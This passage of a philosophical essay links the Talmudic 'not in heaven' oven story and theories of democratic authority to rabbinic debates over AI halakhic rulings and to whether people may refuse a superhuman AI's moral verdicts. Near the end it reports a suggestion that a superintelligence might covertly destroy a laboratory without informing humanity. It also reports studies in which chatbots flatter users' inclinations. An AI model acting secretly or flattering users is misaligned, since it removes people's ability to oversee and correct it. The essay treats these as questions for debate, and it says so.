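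But Walzer also says that the story does not show which rabbi was right about the substance. This is hard to reconcile with his own retelling, in which the voice announces that the law is as Eliezer says "in all matters". His 1981 argument does not depend on this uncertainty, since it assumes from the start that the philosopher is right.

The sages are also an awkward example of a self-governing people, since most of those bound by their rulings had no vote. In the 1981 essay, Walzer worries about judges who take questions away from the public because they think they know better. He also describes the people as the successors of gods and absolute kings. The sages still regarded God as the source of the law, so they could use Walzer's argument only if God had handed the decision to them.

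Walzer sets two limits on the people's right to decide. They may not single out individuals or groups for special treatment, except when electing someone to office, and they may not give up their own future right to decide or take it from anyone among them. The vote on the oven respected both limits, at least among the scholars, because it applied to every oven of that design and Eliezer could vote again on the next question.

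The ban does not meet these limits, because it fell on one man, Eliezer, and kept him out of the discussions in which the sages made their decisions. The sages could reply that they were applying a general rule against scholars who defy the majority, just as a court applies a general law when it sentences one thief. That might satisfy the first limit but not the second, because Eliezer would still have been excluded from later decisions. Walzer's retelling of the story stops before the ban.

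### When everyone agrees about who is wiser

Suppose every member of a community accepts that some adviser judges better than the community does on every question. Then nobody is left to make the reasonable objection that Estlund relies on. He wrote in the exchange with Caplan that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, and this adviser's claim meets that condition.

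Part of Estlund's case survives. Jason Brennan, in a book excerpt posted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat. She still may not force him to follow a diet. Agreeing that someone knows best is different from agreeing to be ruled by her, so Estlund can still ask what gives her the right to rule.

But the example is about Brennan's own meals. If he were cooking for a child with a dangerous allergy, his relative's knowledge would matter much more. Brennan draws a conclusion from such cases that few democrats would like. He argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised competently and by competent people. He agrees with Estlund that knowing best gives nobody a right to rule, but he thinks that incompetent voters have no right to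 impose their choices on others either. This argument applies easily to a majority that admits it judges badly, because the people who have to live with its decisions can ask what makes it boss.

Estlund's own theory of duty could also be used against the refusers. He thinks people can come under an authority without agreeing to it if refusing would be wrong, which he calls "normative consent". Suppose a friend who has helped you a great deal lately needs help cleaning out his garage and asks you to work under his direction. If it would be wrong to say no, Estlund thinks you have a duty to do as your friend asks even if you refuse. A community that would do serious wrong by refusing its adviser might therefore already have a duty to follow her.

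That duty would not let her force them, since Estlund says that the friend may not coerce you into helping. The duty also depends on the refusal being wrong. Refusing an adviser might well be wrong if the advice would save lives, but it might not be if the advice would save a few ovens from being broken.

Another argument for resisting experts does not rely on disagreement about who they are. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, builds on Raz's idea that an authority has to help the people who follow it. Experts do not help if working out what they require is as hard as working out the answer oneself. In politics, citizens may also have reason to follow different experts, so that none of them has general authority over everyone. These are realistic worries about most advisers, but the community in this example has agreed on one adviser, who may speak as plainly as the voice in the study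 hall.

The concession does not weaken Walzer's right to decide, since he never based it on doubt. But a citizen who accepts that A is right has concluded, in Walzer's terms, that the people ought to choose A. If everybody has reached that conclusion, it is hard to see why anyone should vote for B. They have the right to choose B, just as a man has the right to spend his wages on something he knows he will regret, but that right gives them no reason to do so.

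Walzer does suggest one reason, which is that people value laws that come out of their own history, much as someone might feel uneasy about replacing a familiar possession with a more perfect model. That can justify keeping a slightly worse law. But if the adviser is wiser about everything, she has presumably taken their attachment into account. If she still recommends A, they have to admit that B is the worse choice even counting that attachment.

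The same difficulty affects Raz's independence condition. The community may say that people should decide some question for themselves. Their wiser adviser may disagree, and they have conceded that she judges better on every question, including whether this one should be left to them. They can keep the exemption only if she agrees. She well might, since a wise adviser would probably often tell people that some choice is theirs to make.

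### A day of rest and a locked clinic

Whether greater wisdom gives a right to decide depends largely on what the decision is about, as two invented towns show. The first has a thousand adults and closes its shops one day a week. An adviser whom everyone accepts as wiser recommends Wednesday, because it is the only day when no boats bring fresh fish. The townspeople agree that she is right about the fish, but they vote 600 to 400 to close on Mondays, as the town did in their grandparents' time, and they lose a few crates of fish each week.

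The right to err is plausible here. The townspeople bear the consequences of a mistake, they can vote again next year, and most of the benefit comes from resting on the same day, whichever day they choose. Raz could exempt the question, because deciding together how to spend the week is part of what makes the town theirs. Estlund could say that nobody does wrong by declining to let the adviser decide it. The vote also stays within Walzer's limits.

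But suppose that fifty families must rest on Saturdays for religious reasons and now lose two days' trade a week. Much of the harm from the majority's mistake then falls on them. If the adviser says this is unfair, "it is our decision" is a poor answer, especially when the town could easily let those families open on Mondays.

Those families would also deny that the day of rest can be decided by a vote. They believe God fixed the Sabbath, as the Qumran community believed he had fixed the dates of the festivals. They could let the town choose when to close its shops, but not when the Sabbath falls. So whether a community may choose a worse answer depends partly on whether the question was the community's to decide, which the sages and their critics dispute in the case of the oven.

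The second town, which has one clinic, votes 900 to 100 to stop treating the families who settled across the river. The adviser says this is wrong, and the town admits she is right but votes the same way again. A child from one of those families then falls ill with pneumonia, and the clinic has the medicine she needs.

All three philosophers would reject the town's claim here. For Raz, the value of deciding for oneself cannot outweigh the child's life, and the 900 are not even deciding about themselves. Estlund gives no weight to objections from people who simply want to subordinate others. He also says there must be limits on which unjust laws a fair procedure can make binding, though he does not say exactly where they lie. The rule breaks Walzer's ban on singling out a group, and a child who dies of pneumonia will never take part in a later vote.

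A third vote would be harder to judge. Suppose the town closes the clinic to everyone to lower its taxes. The adviser says this is wrong because some people who cannot travel will die, and the town admits it. The rule names no group and leaves the next vote open, so it seems to stay within Walzer's two limits. He discusses a right to welfare, based on the argument that starving people can hardly act as citizens, and calls it defensible. But he warns that judges who enforced it would end up controlling much of the state's budget, and he would want the people to authorise it first.

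Walzer's position is easier to accept if the town has made an honest mistake. If it believed the money would save more lives elsewhere, for example, its critics should argue with it and try to win the next vote. But this town has admitted that its choice is wrong and that people will die as a result. A right to err protects people who are trying to get the answer right, and it is doubtful that it should extend to a majority that has stopped trying when other people's lives are at stake.

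Even so, the adviser would not become the town's ruler. Walzer accepts that someone may have to enforce his two limits against the people. A court could do that in the second town by striking down the rule that locked the families out. A doctor from the next town could cross the river and treat the child. Neither the court nor the doctor would need a general right to govern the town, which could still close its shops on Mondays.

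## Whether rabbis may rely on AI for rulings

The adviser in those two towns is imaginary, but since 2023 people have been asking ChatGPT and similar programs questions about Jewish law, and rabbis have had to say whether anyone may act on the answers. Few rabbis, if any, think these programs already know the law better than they do, but several have asked what would follow if a program did.

The most recent statement comes from Aharon Harel, head of the Moriah Yeshiva. Amar (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, reports a lesson in which Harel says he tries something with AI almost every day. He still denies that it has any authority to rule.

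### Faults that better machines could remove

Harel's first complaint is that AI makes things up. It has referred him to rabbinic rulings that do not exist, with credible-looking book titles, and he says he finds invented material almost every time he asks a complex question. He keeps using it because it "gets half the things right".

Daniel Mann's *AI for Halacha* (August 2026) gives a fuller list of AI's faults. Mann answers readers' questions for Eretz Hemdah, a rabbinical institute in Jerusalem. He says AI may miss part of a question and answer a similar one, or interpret one source correctly but overlook that most authorities disagree with it. He compares it to a brilliant study partner who is new to Torah. While writing, he asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but they gave different answers about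 the foods that authorities dispute, some more accurate than others.

AI has progressed faster than one rabbi expected. Brand, in *The Intersection of Halacha and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in 2023 Yitzchak Breitowitz thought AI might answer basic questions suitably in ten to fifteen years. Three years later, Mann's impression was that it usually gets clear, undisputed matters right.

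Another common complaint is that a machine lacks a rabbi's knowledge of the person asking. Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi, argued in a lecture that a rabbi should rule differently for each person, which software may not be able to do. Michael Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, a column from 2023, answers that software may well learn to do this. He also thinks it isn't the rabbi's job, and that the rabbi should set out the permitted options and the drawbacks of each and let the questioner choose.

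Abraham takes the problem more seriously in a later column, *Man and Machine*. He notes that someone far from the questioner's experience can misjudge the case, but that this is also true of human rabbis. If empathy is mainly processing information about someone's condition, a machine may be able to imitate it. Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings* adds that AI could learn how emotions work from the huge number of existing rulings, and that some human authorities barely consider emotions.

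### Information and rulings

Mann also considers a future in which machines surpass people in memory, analysis and the application of halakhah. Even then, he would trust them with information but not with rulings. A person who has forgotten a clear point of law can ask the machine, just as people have always asked a more knowledgeable acquaintance. But a new question, or a dilemma with conflicting factors or personal sensitivities, needs a ruling from human scholars.

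Harel divides the work into four parts: supplying information, deciding between opinions, applying the law and developing new law. He would let AI help with the first, provided someone checks the sources in the books themselves, but he won't let it decide between authorities. For new or complex cases, he calls it "a pretty good starter". In the week of his lesson, he received a question he could not find in the Shulchan Aruch, the standard sixteenth-century code. AI suggested a direction, which he followed up in medieval and later authorities before consulting another rabbi.

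Gil Student, an American rabbi who works for the Orthodox Union, gives this distinction a legal basis. His 2023 essay in Jewish Vues, *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*, starts from the Talmud's rule that a student may not rule in front of his teacher. Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German authority, allowed the student to repeat a ruling he had found in a book, because he would only be passing on what he knew. Student says a computer can do that too, perhaps better than a person.

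Student thinks a ruling does more than describe the law. The Talmud says that once one rabbi has forbidden something, another may not permit it. One explanation is that the first rabbi's answer gave the thing a religious status. When someone asks a rabbi whether a chicken is kosher, his ruling determines the chicken's status for that person. This resembles the defence that the sages' vote made the oven impure. If Student is right, even a machine that can draw on every book can't report the chicken's status, because the chicken has none until a rabbi rules.

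The line between information and a ruling is harder to draw. Someone who asks which blessing to say over a snack may not know that authorities disagree about it, so the machine has to recognise that the question needs a rabbi. Mann's test suggests that current models don't do this reliably. A much better machine might do it better than most rabbis, but people would then be relying on the machine to decide which questions need a rabbi.

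The Orthodox Union has tried to build that warning into its app, Ohrbit. In an interview in Rabbinical Alliance (2026), Student says the app's chatbot draws on well over 100,000 recorded lectures, and that it answers the user's question but also explains why they should ask a rabbi. He says people are already asking ChatGPT, and it would be wrong to abandon them to it. Mann is stricter, and thinks it is usually highly irresponsible for non-scholars to get Torah information from AI at all.

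### What a perfect machine would still lack

Harel says, "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven." He is afraid of answering people's questions incorrectly, and he considers that fear part of ruling. An AI that apologises for a mistake is not being humble. Harel clearly thinks fear does more than make rabbis careful, since he objects even to an AI that no longer makes things up.

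He also says that rabbis receive divine help, which sages in the Talmud prayed for. Student doubts that this rules out a machine. God might help for the rabbi's sake, and a machine deserves no such favour. But if the help is for the sake of the person asking, Student sees no reason why God could not give it through a machine.

Student's own objection is that only people bound by the commandments can give rulings. He cites Isaac of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French rabbi who counted giving rulings as a commandment. By Student's reasoning, a qualified Jewish woman or even a child can rule, but a gentile or a machine cannot. He admits he knows of no text that says a gentile may not rule. A reader of Abraham's column makes the same objection, that AI "is commanded in nothing", and says he would refuse its ruling even if it were correct. Abraham had already told another reader that people may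 learn Torah from a gentile who knows it, if they trust him to tell the truth.

Scribe Quarterly (2025) describes a view that scholars get their authority from their teachers and from demonstrated skill. A machine could demonstrate skill, but it would be hard to argue that it had a teacher. Student (2025) still thinks a Torah book written by AI could be acceptable, even one with new ideas, as long as senior scholars review and endorse it.

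Before chatbots were common, the Conservative movement's law committee voted 18 to 0 for *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a responsum, or written legal opinion, by Daniel Nevins (2019). Nevins mostly addressed questions about what machines do, such as whether a Jew is liable for work a machine does for him on the Sabbath, whether autonomous systems may make life-or-death decisions, and whether a robot could count as a Jew. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he sums up his view that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but a human must remain responsible.

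That requirement may achieve little if the machine is far better than the person. A rabbi who signs answers he cannot check is responsible in name, but he adds nothing to them. Harel has the same worry when he asks what is left of a rabbi's work if the rabbi only passes on AI's answers.

Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, leaders have gone furthest in opposing AI, though mostly not over rulings. In January 2026, elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against it. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI* that they feared people used to agreeable chatbots would cope badly with friction at home. They also argued that exposition of the Torah must come from a Jew, who has a soul, and that the toil of study is part of what makes it holy. One leader told Keene that a person should open the book and find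 his own question and answer, rather than get a talk for the Sabbath table at the push of a button.

In February, senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade any interaction with AI and called it "the evil inclination of our generation" (Israel National News, *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In an emergency broadcast in May, the head of the Satmar Hasidim warned that even a filtered phone can now connect to impurity (Byron, *The Jewish Case Against AI*, 2026). Other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood plan and argued that AI has permissible uses.

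The argument from toil gets stronger as the machine improves, since a machine that answers everything leaves students less to do. But the argument is about study. Someone who just needs to know whether his chicken is kosher skips the toil as much by asking a rabbi as by asking a machine.

Tzohar, an Israeli rabbinical organisation, has a reason that does apply to that person. In Exodus, Moses tells his father-in-law that the people come to him for judgment "to seek God", which Tzohar takes to mean that they want contact with another person who serves God as well as a practical answer. When Cherlow made a similar point earlier, Abraham replied that anyone who wants a relationship should go to a rabbi, but that this is no reason to forbid others to ask a machine.

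### Abraham's case for relying on the machine

Abraham thinks most of the resistance is a phobia, like the fear of self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers. His main example is a saying attributed to Menashe Klein, a rabbi who wrote many volumes of rulings, that a Torah scroll checked by a person who made mistakes is preferable to one checked by a computer that made none. Abraham finds this absurd, because the purpose of checking a scroll is to find its mistakes.

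Abraham's argument depends on the difference between expertise and authority. The ancient high court had formal authority, so people had to obey it. Today's rabbis, he says, have only expertise, so nobody has to obey them, but people may rely on them because they are probably right. If a machine becomes equally expert, people may rely on it for the same reason. He suggests testing it on the exams for rabbinical ordination. A community can also give its local rabbi formal authority by consent, but he says it could give a cattle herder the same authority. He makes an exception only for a binding court, and says that a high court of thinking machines might be a different discussion.

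In a January 2024 reply, a reader who signs himself A' argued that a layperson who asks a machine about a disputed question of biblical law would have to follow the stricter view, even if the machine had reasoned exactly as a lenient rabbi would. The Talmud says that if two equally great sages give a layperson conflicting answers on a matter of biblical law, he must follow the stricter one. A' explains that laypeople can still follow lenient rulings on disputed questions, as they often do, because someone who asks a single sage accepts him as his rabbi on that question and so may treat the sage's opinion as his own. A machine keeps no commandments and has no opinion that it lives by, so the layperson has nothing to adopt.

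Abraham answered that A' was assuming what he needed to prove. He added that a well-trained AI will usually follow some lenient human authority anyway. This second answer works only while the AI stays within what human authorities have said.

### Where "not in heaven" comes in

Mann says the Torah's procedure for hard cases, in Deuteronomy 17, involves human scholars, and he cites the oven story to show that this procedure "outweighs even a divine omen". If a real sign from heaven could not replace the scholars, a very good computer presumably can't either. This argument doesn't depend on the computer making mistakes, so it would still work if everyone agreed that the computer gave better rulings.

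*AI Paskening Halacha*, a column on a site for Chabad Hasidim, makes a similar argument without using the "Not in Heaven" story. It says that the Torah sends people to the judges living "in your days" and gives Israel's leaders the power to decide the law, and that only a soul in a body can decide it. Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi whom Abraham quotes, likewise says that only human thought can decide halakhah.

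The other objections have different grounds. Student's objection would also exclude a learned gentile, who is on earth just as a rabbi is. Harel's objection is about the character of the person who rules. He even brings heaven back into the process by appealing to divine help, though quietly helping a judge to think is different from announcing the answer to the whole study hall.

A machine is also not much like a voice from heaven. People built it and trained it on their books, and it can give reasons, which the voice did not. Even Maimonides, who barred prophets from settling the law by revelation, counted their opinions when they reasoned. So "not in heaven" bears on whether rabbis must accept a machine's conclusion when its arguments have not persuaded them, but it gives them no ground for refusing to consider those arguments.

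A questioner on Abraham's website objected that if God gave the law to human beings, human understanding should decide it, even when it misses the objective truth. Abraham replied, in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, that the machine rules as a human being would have ruled, because it "imitates his judgment".

This is a good answer for some machines. Suppose a program has learned from all of a rabbi's past rulings, and its answers to a thousand new questions match his on 980. Someone who cannot reach the rabbi could reasonably ask the program, as he might ask the rabbi's best student. Now suppose the rabbi reconsiders the other twenty and decides that the program was right about twelve of them. On those twelve, it failed to predict his answer and gave a better one. Abraham could still say that it imitated the rabbi on a day when he was thinking more clearly, since the rabbi now agrees with it.

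But suppose the program rules an oven pure for a reason no living scholar can follow, and every scholar who studies the question thinks the oven is impure. The program is no longer predicting human judgment, because the scholars have already judged and its ruling contradicts theirs. It is more like Rabbi Meir, whom the law does not follow because his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. To call this imitation, we would have to imagine scholars far cleverer than any who have lived, but the questioner asked about actual people's understanding.

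Abraham could argue from expertise that people may rely on the program because it is probably right, but he would not ask the scholars to defer to it. When a second reader, Shlomo, asked why he should set aside his own view for a machine's, Abraham answered, "Who told you to set aside your own view?" (He did not answer when Shlomo also asked whether a religious court would count the machine among its judges.) His reply to the first question fits his reading of the oven story, in which sages must rely on their own judgment. It also fits his remark under the earlier column that he relies on neither rabbis nor software, because "the arguments speak, not the arguers". On that view, he could not rely on an argument that nobody can follow.

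Abraham lets a layperson with no view of his own rely on whoever knows the material, so he could bake in an oven that every rabbi in town calls impure. If enough of his neighbours did the same, the community would no longer follow the law its scholars taught. Nahmanides wanted people to obey even a mistaken court to prevent this, but he was thinking of a court with formal authority, and Abraham says that today's rabbis have none.

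## Whether people may refuse the moral verdict of a superhuman AI

A superhuman AI is one that judges better than any human in the matter in question. Its ruling on an oven would mainly affect the people who bake in it, but it might also rule that a whole society is treating someone cruelly. In December 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel asked two prominent AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, about the oven story. They share the names of its rivals, Rabbi Eliezer and Rabbi Joshua (Yoshua is the Hebrew form of Joshua). In her Vox essay, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (2025), each man more or less sides with his namesake.

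### Two researchers and their namesakes

Bengio told Samuel that even a god-like intelligence should not decide for people what they want. He said that human values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason, so they are "our truth" and not an external one. When Samuel asked whether he would accept an AI that worked out what people would want if they knew more, Bengio said he was not willing to give up people's sovereignty over that decision.

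If nothing outside human beings settles what they want, a wiser mind has no hidden fact about it to tell them. Likewise, if the sages' vote made the law, the heavenly voice had no legal fact to report. But people can know exactly what they want and still treat others badly. The town that closed its clinic to the families across the river wanted to keep them out. Its adviser did not dispute that, but she said that keeping them out was wrong.

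Yudkowsky grew up in the Orthodox Jewish world and remembered the story well. Although he is better known for a book warning that AI is going to kill everyone, he thinks making a superintelligence safe is an engineering problem that people could solve in principle. Once they have solved it, he wants them to build one and use it widely. Samuel asked him whether it should make decisions as grave as dropping a bomb. Yudkowsky was "broadly okay" with that if 80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent about what they would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

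Samuel also spoke to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who writes about hard choices, in which no option is best. A woman may be torn between becoming a nun and becoming a mother. No common measure ranks the two lives, so she cannot discover the right answer and has to commit herself to one life or the other. Joe Edelman, who co-leads a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute, thinks developers can train an AI to recognise such cases and answer "I don't know". Samuel wondered whether the AI would then say nothing about anything important. Chang said it probably would, and that this is what we want.

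People would have no verdict to refuse on these questions. Chang's view is close to the Ritva's, that the Torah held forty-nine grounds for each side and no further fact to decide between them. But it does not cover a choice between a cruel policy and a kind one. If the AI judges better than people do, it is presumably also better at telling which choices are hard, so a town could not escape its verdict on the clinic by calling the question hard.

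Chang and Edelman also worry about people handing over too many decisions. Chang expects people's skills and their sensitivity to values to waste away if machines do most of the choosing. Edelman feels that people are on earth to figure things out, and that an AI that did it for them would take away the meaning of life. These are good reasons not to ask an AI about everything, but weaker reasons to reject a verdict it has already given, because people who learn that they are hurting someone cannot keep doing so while they work it out for themselves.

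### The case for deferring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "principle of epistemic deference" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it this way: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The principle is about beliefs, so Estlund could accept it and still ask what makes the AI boss. Bostrom also discusses building an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is, since it would understand the question better than its makers. A reader's summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 13* (2020), adds that if the AI found no moral truths of the required kind, it would fall back on another goal or shut itself down.

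Bostrom's fallback comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where it was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would have chosen. He extends the idea to humanity by proposing that the AI act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. It should act only where these imagined wishes agree, though a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent.

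The proposal changes what it means to refuse. The sages told heaven that the decision was theirs. If people said the same to an AI of this kind, it would reply that its verdict is already their own, because it is what they would have decided with better information. Likewise, Fred can hardly complain of being overruled when someone hands him box B, since he would have chosen it himself had he known more.

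Fred's case is easy, though, because he would agree as soon as he looked into the boxes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain people's extrapolated wishes to their present selves. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. He would let one person act on another's extrapolated wishes only at a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He does not extend this rule to an AI, for which he says different precautions apply.

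One precaution is to treat "stop" and "do this" differently. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A warning that nobody understands should therefore carry more weight than an order that nobody understands. (By the time he published the essay, he regarded such rules as optional extras that humanity might or might not want.)

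Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the best example for deference. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead told it to work out what they would want on reflection, and then looked at the answer, the lack of glorious deaths would have horrified them. By refusing that answer, they would have rejected moral progress.

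But their machine might also have contained an error that turned their world into paperclips, and then looking at the answer would have saved them. The Greeks would be horrified whether or not the machine had erred. Arbital describes a possible compromise in which one volunteer sees the answer and may tell the machine only to proceed or to stop. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off on "stop", to keep everyone else from learning more and tampering with the result. So even this account, which favours deference, may leave one person the power to refuse. It also describes the whole scheme as far too difficult for anyone's first superhuman AI.

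### Weighing a verdict with other evidence

People can treat a wiser source's opinion as evidence without either obeying or ignoring it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts this with "AI preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for preemptionism relies on track records, as does Raz's argument for authority.

Lange replies that even an excellent system may have missed something its user knows. The user may find this hard to notice, because an AI shows no hesitation on questions beyond its competence and often gives no usable account of its reasoning. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a bare diagnosis is left with no reasons at all. She should therefore defer by default to a system with a proven record, unless the question lies outside the field in which it was tested, the system shows bias or repeated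 errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, similarly recommend that people who worry about losing their practical wisdom reason for themselves as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's output.

Neither view defends the sages. Rabbi Jeremiah said that we pay no attention to a heavenly voice, but Lange would have wanted him to weigh it alongside the arguments about sand and clay. Once the sages conceded that the voice was right, it would have outweighed every other consideration.

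Lange's first exception matters much more for moral questions than for medical ones. Researchers can check an AI that reads scans against later biopsies, but they have no comparable check for whether a practice is unjust. They could test the AI on moral questions that people now consider settled, such as slavery, but passing would show only that it agrees with present opinion where that opinion is confident. People need to think about refusing only when the AI contradicts everybody, and the test would not show how reliable it is in those cases.

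### How people respond to AI moral advice

People already ask chatbots for moral advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured how people receive it, using twenty dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a 2023 pilot study, some participants compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. A group of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance with so narrow a margin.

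The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to get it from a human expert. In the group that read both pieces of advice with their sources labeled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% in the group that read them without labels. Much of the resistance to AI advice therefore seems to disappear when people read it. Meincke and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans, or even from Appiah.

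People may prefer AI moral advice partly because of its style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes that objection to an earlier experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, which compared GPT-4's answers with those of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. But a preference for advice is not evidence that the advice is right. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and showed a bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people do not have.

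Liking advice is also different from acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people and real money. Some of them had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. Those who talked to the AI rated their adviser nearly a full standard deviation higher on both rationality and trustworthiness than those who talked to a person. Yet the AI group gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

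A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI affirmed what people were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of twenty tries. In conversations where it suggested a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that a model's output depends on its user as well as on the model.

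The voice in the study hall rebuked everyone there except Eliezer. If an adviser instead adjusts its verdicts to match what a community already thinks, the community will seldom have a verdict to refuse, and may mistake its own opinion for a wiser one.

Advice can still change what people think is right. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it changed their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Hills would find this discouraging, since these people changed their minds without understanding why. None of the advisers in these studies was superhuman, so the studies cannot show how people would respond to a superhuman one. They do suggest that many people will accept a confident moral verdict without asking for reasons.

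### How an AI differs from God

The sages refused the verdict of God, who had given them their law. *Creatures and creators* mentions a traditional view, perhaps Locke's, that God's authority comes from something like a property right over the world he made. People made AI, so on this view they would have rights over it and it would have none over them. *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in October 2026 against treating AI as a religious authority.

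This difference makes refusal easier to defend in one way. Unlike the sages, people who refuse an AI's verdict do not have to show that the wiser party gave up a right to decide, because an AI never had one. It would also be hard to argue that the public has agreed to obey a superhuman AI. In a poll that Samuel cites, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop one until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should.

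But Joshua's best defence of the sages was that God had left the decision to them. A town that refuses an AI's verdict cannot cite such permission, so it needs its own reasons for deciding, such as the ones Walzer gives.

The refusers also cannot expect to learn later that the AI was pleased, as the rabbis learned from Elijah that God had laughed. Samuel compares God's laughter with an idea of the philosopher of religion John Hick, that God keeps some distance from human affairs so that people can develop agency and character. Engineers could build an AI to keep its distance too. But Hick's idea is a reason for a wise being to withhold its verdicts, and it doesn't settle how people should respond to one they have heard.

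People have better grounds for doubting an AI than the sages had for doubting heaven, because its opinions depend on how a company trained it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas to two older OpenAI models a thousand times each. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o never advised this, but o1-mini did in 40.1% of its answers. Someone who treated either model as a voice from heaven would have received different moral guidance after switching to the other.

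A training method can also leave out disagreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical ethics advice from one ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Its advice therefore predicted what that one ethicist would say, though a patient might easily have taken it for something more impartial.

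Unlike the heavenly voice, an AI can also argue. People can ask it why it condemns a practice, object, and ask again. A society would have no more excuse for ignoring an AI's good argument than God had for ignoring Moses's in the midrash. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some researchers would give such systems only this role, prompting people to reflect rather than acting as judges.

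A superhuman AI might be clever enough to argue for a false conclusion as convincingly as Rabbi Meir argued that impure things were pure. People's inability to answer its argument would then be weak evidence that the conclusion was true. But if they stopped listening for that reason, they would also miss its sound arguments.

The voice in the oven story only spoke, whereas a powerful AI could act without telling anyone. When Samuel raised the story's point about human agency with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested that if most of humanity would, on reflection, want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, a superintelligence should perhaps destroy it without informing us. Such a "silent divine intervention" would spare people the sages' dilemma of whether to listen to a voice that knows better, but only by taking the decision away from them. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's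 hope in 2004 that people could understand and predict the rules of a good future. If the AI made a mistake, people who never knew it had acted could not correct the mistake.

Some developers try to prevent this. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude generally to put safety before ethics, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. In terms of the oven story, Claude may tell the sages that they are wrong, but it should not bring down the walls. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is the defence from distrust, and it would lose its force if people could establish that a later model's values were sound, which fits with limiting the rule to the present phase.

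The constitution also tells Claude to use its judgment in resolving conflicts. A critic at the Prindle Institute objects that only a being with moral judgment can exercise it, and that producing text that models such judgment may not be the same as exercising it. If the critic is right, calling an AI morally wiser than people could mean only that its answers are better than theirs. People might still be wrong to refuse those answers, just as an accountant can be wrong to reject a calculator's result even though the calculator doesn't understand money.

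### A practice that an AI condemns for reasons nobody can follow

Yudkowsky expects people to discover one day that some ordinary modern practice is a crime, as slavery was. His examples include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. Imagine that an AI with an excellent record on moral questions says that schools seriously wrong the children who attend them, and explains why at great length. The country's best philosophers study the explanation for a year and cannot follow it. In a referendum, 90% of voters decide to keep the schools.

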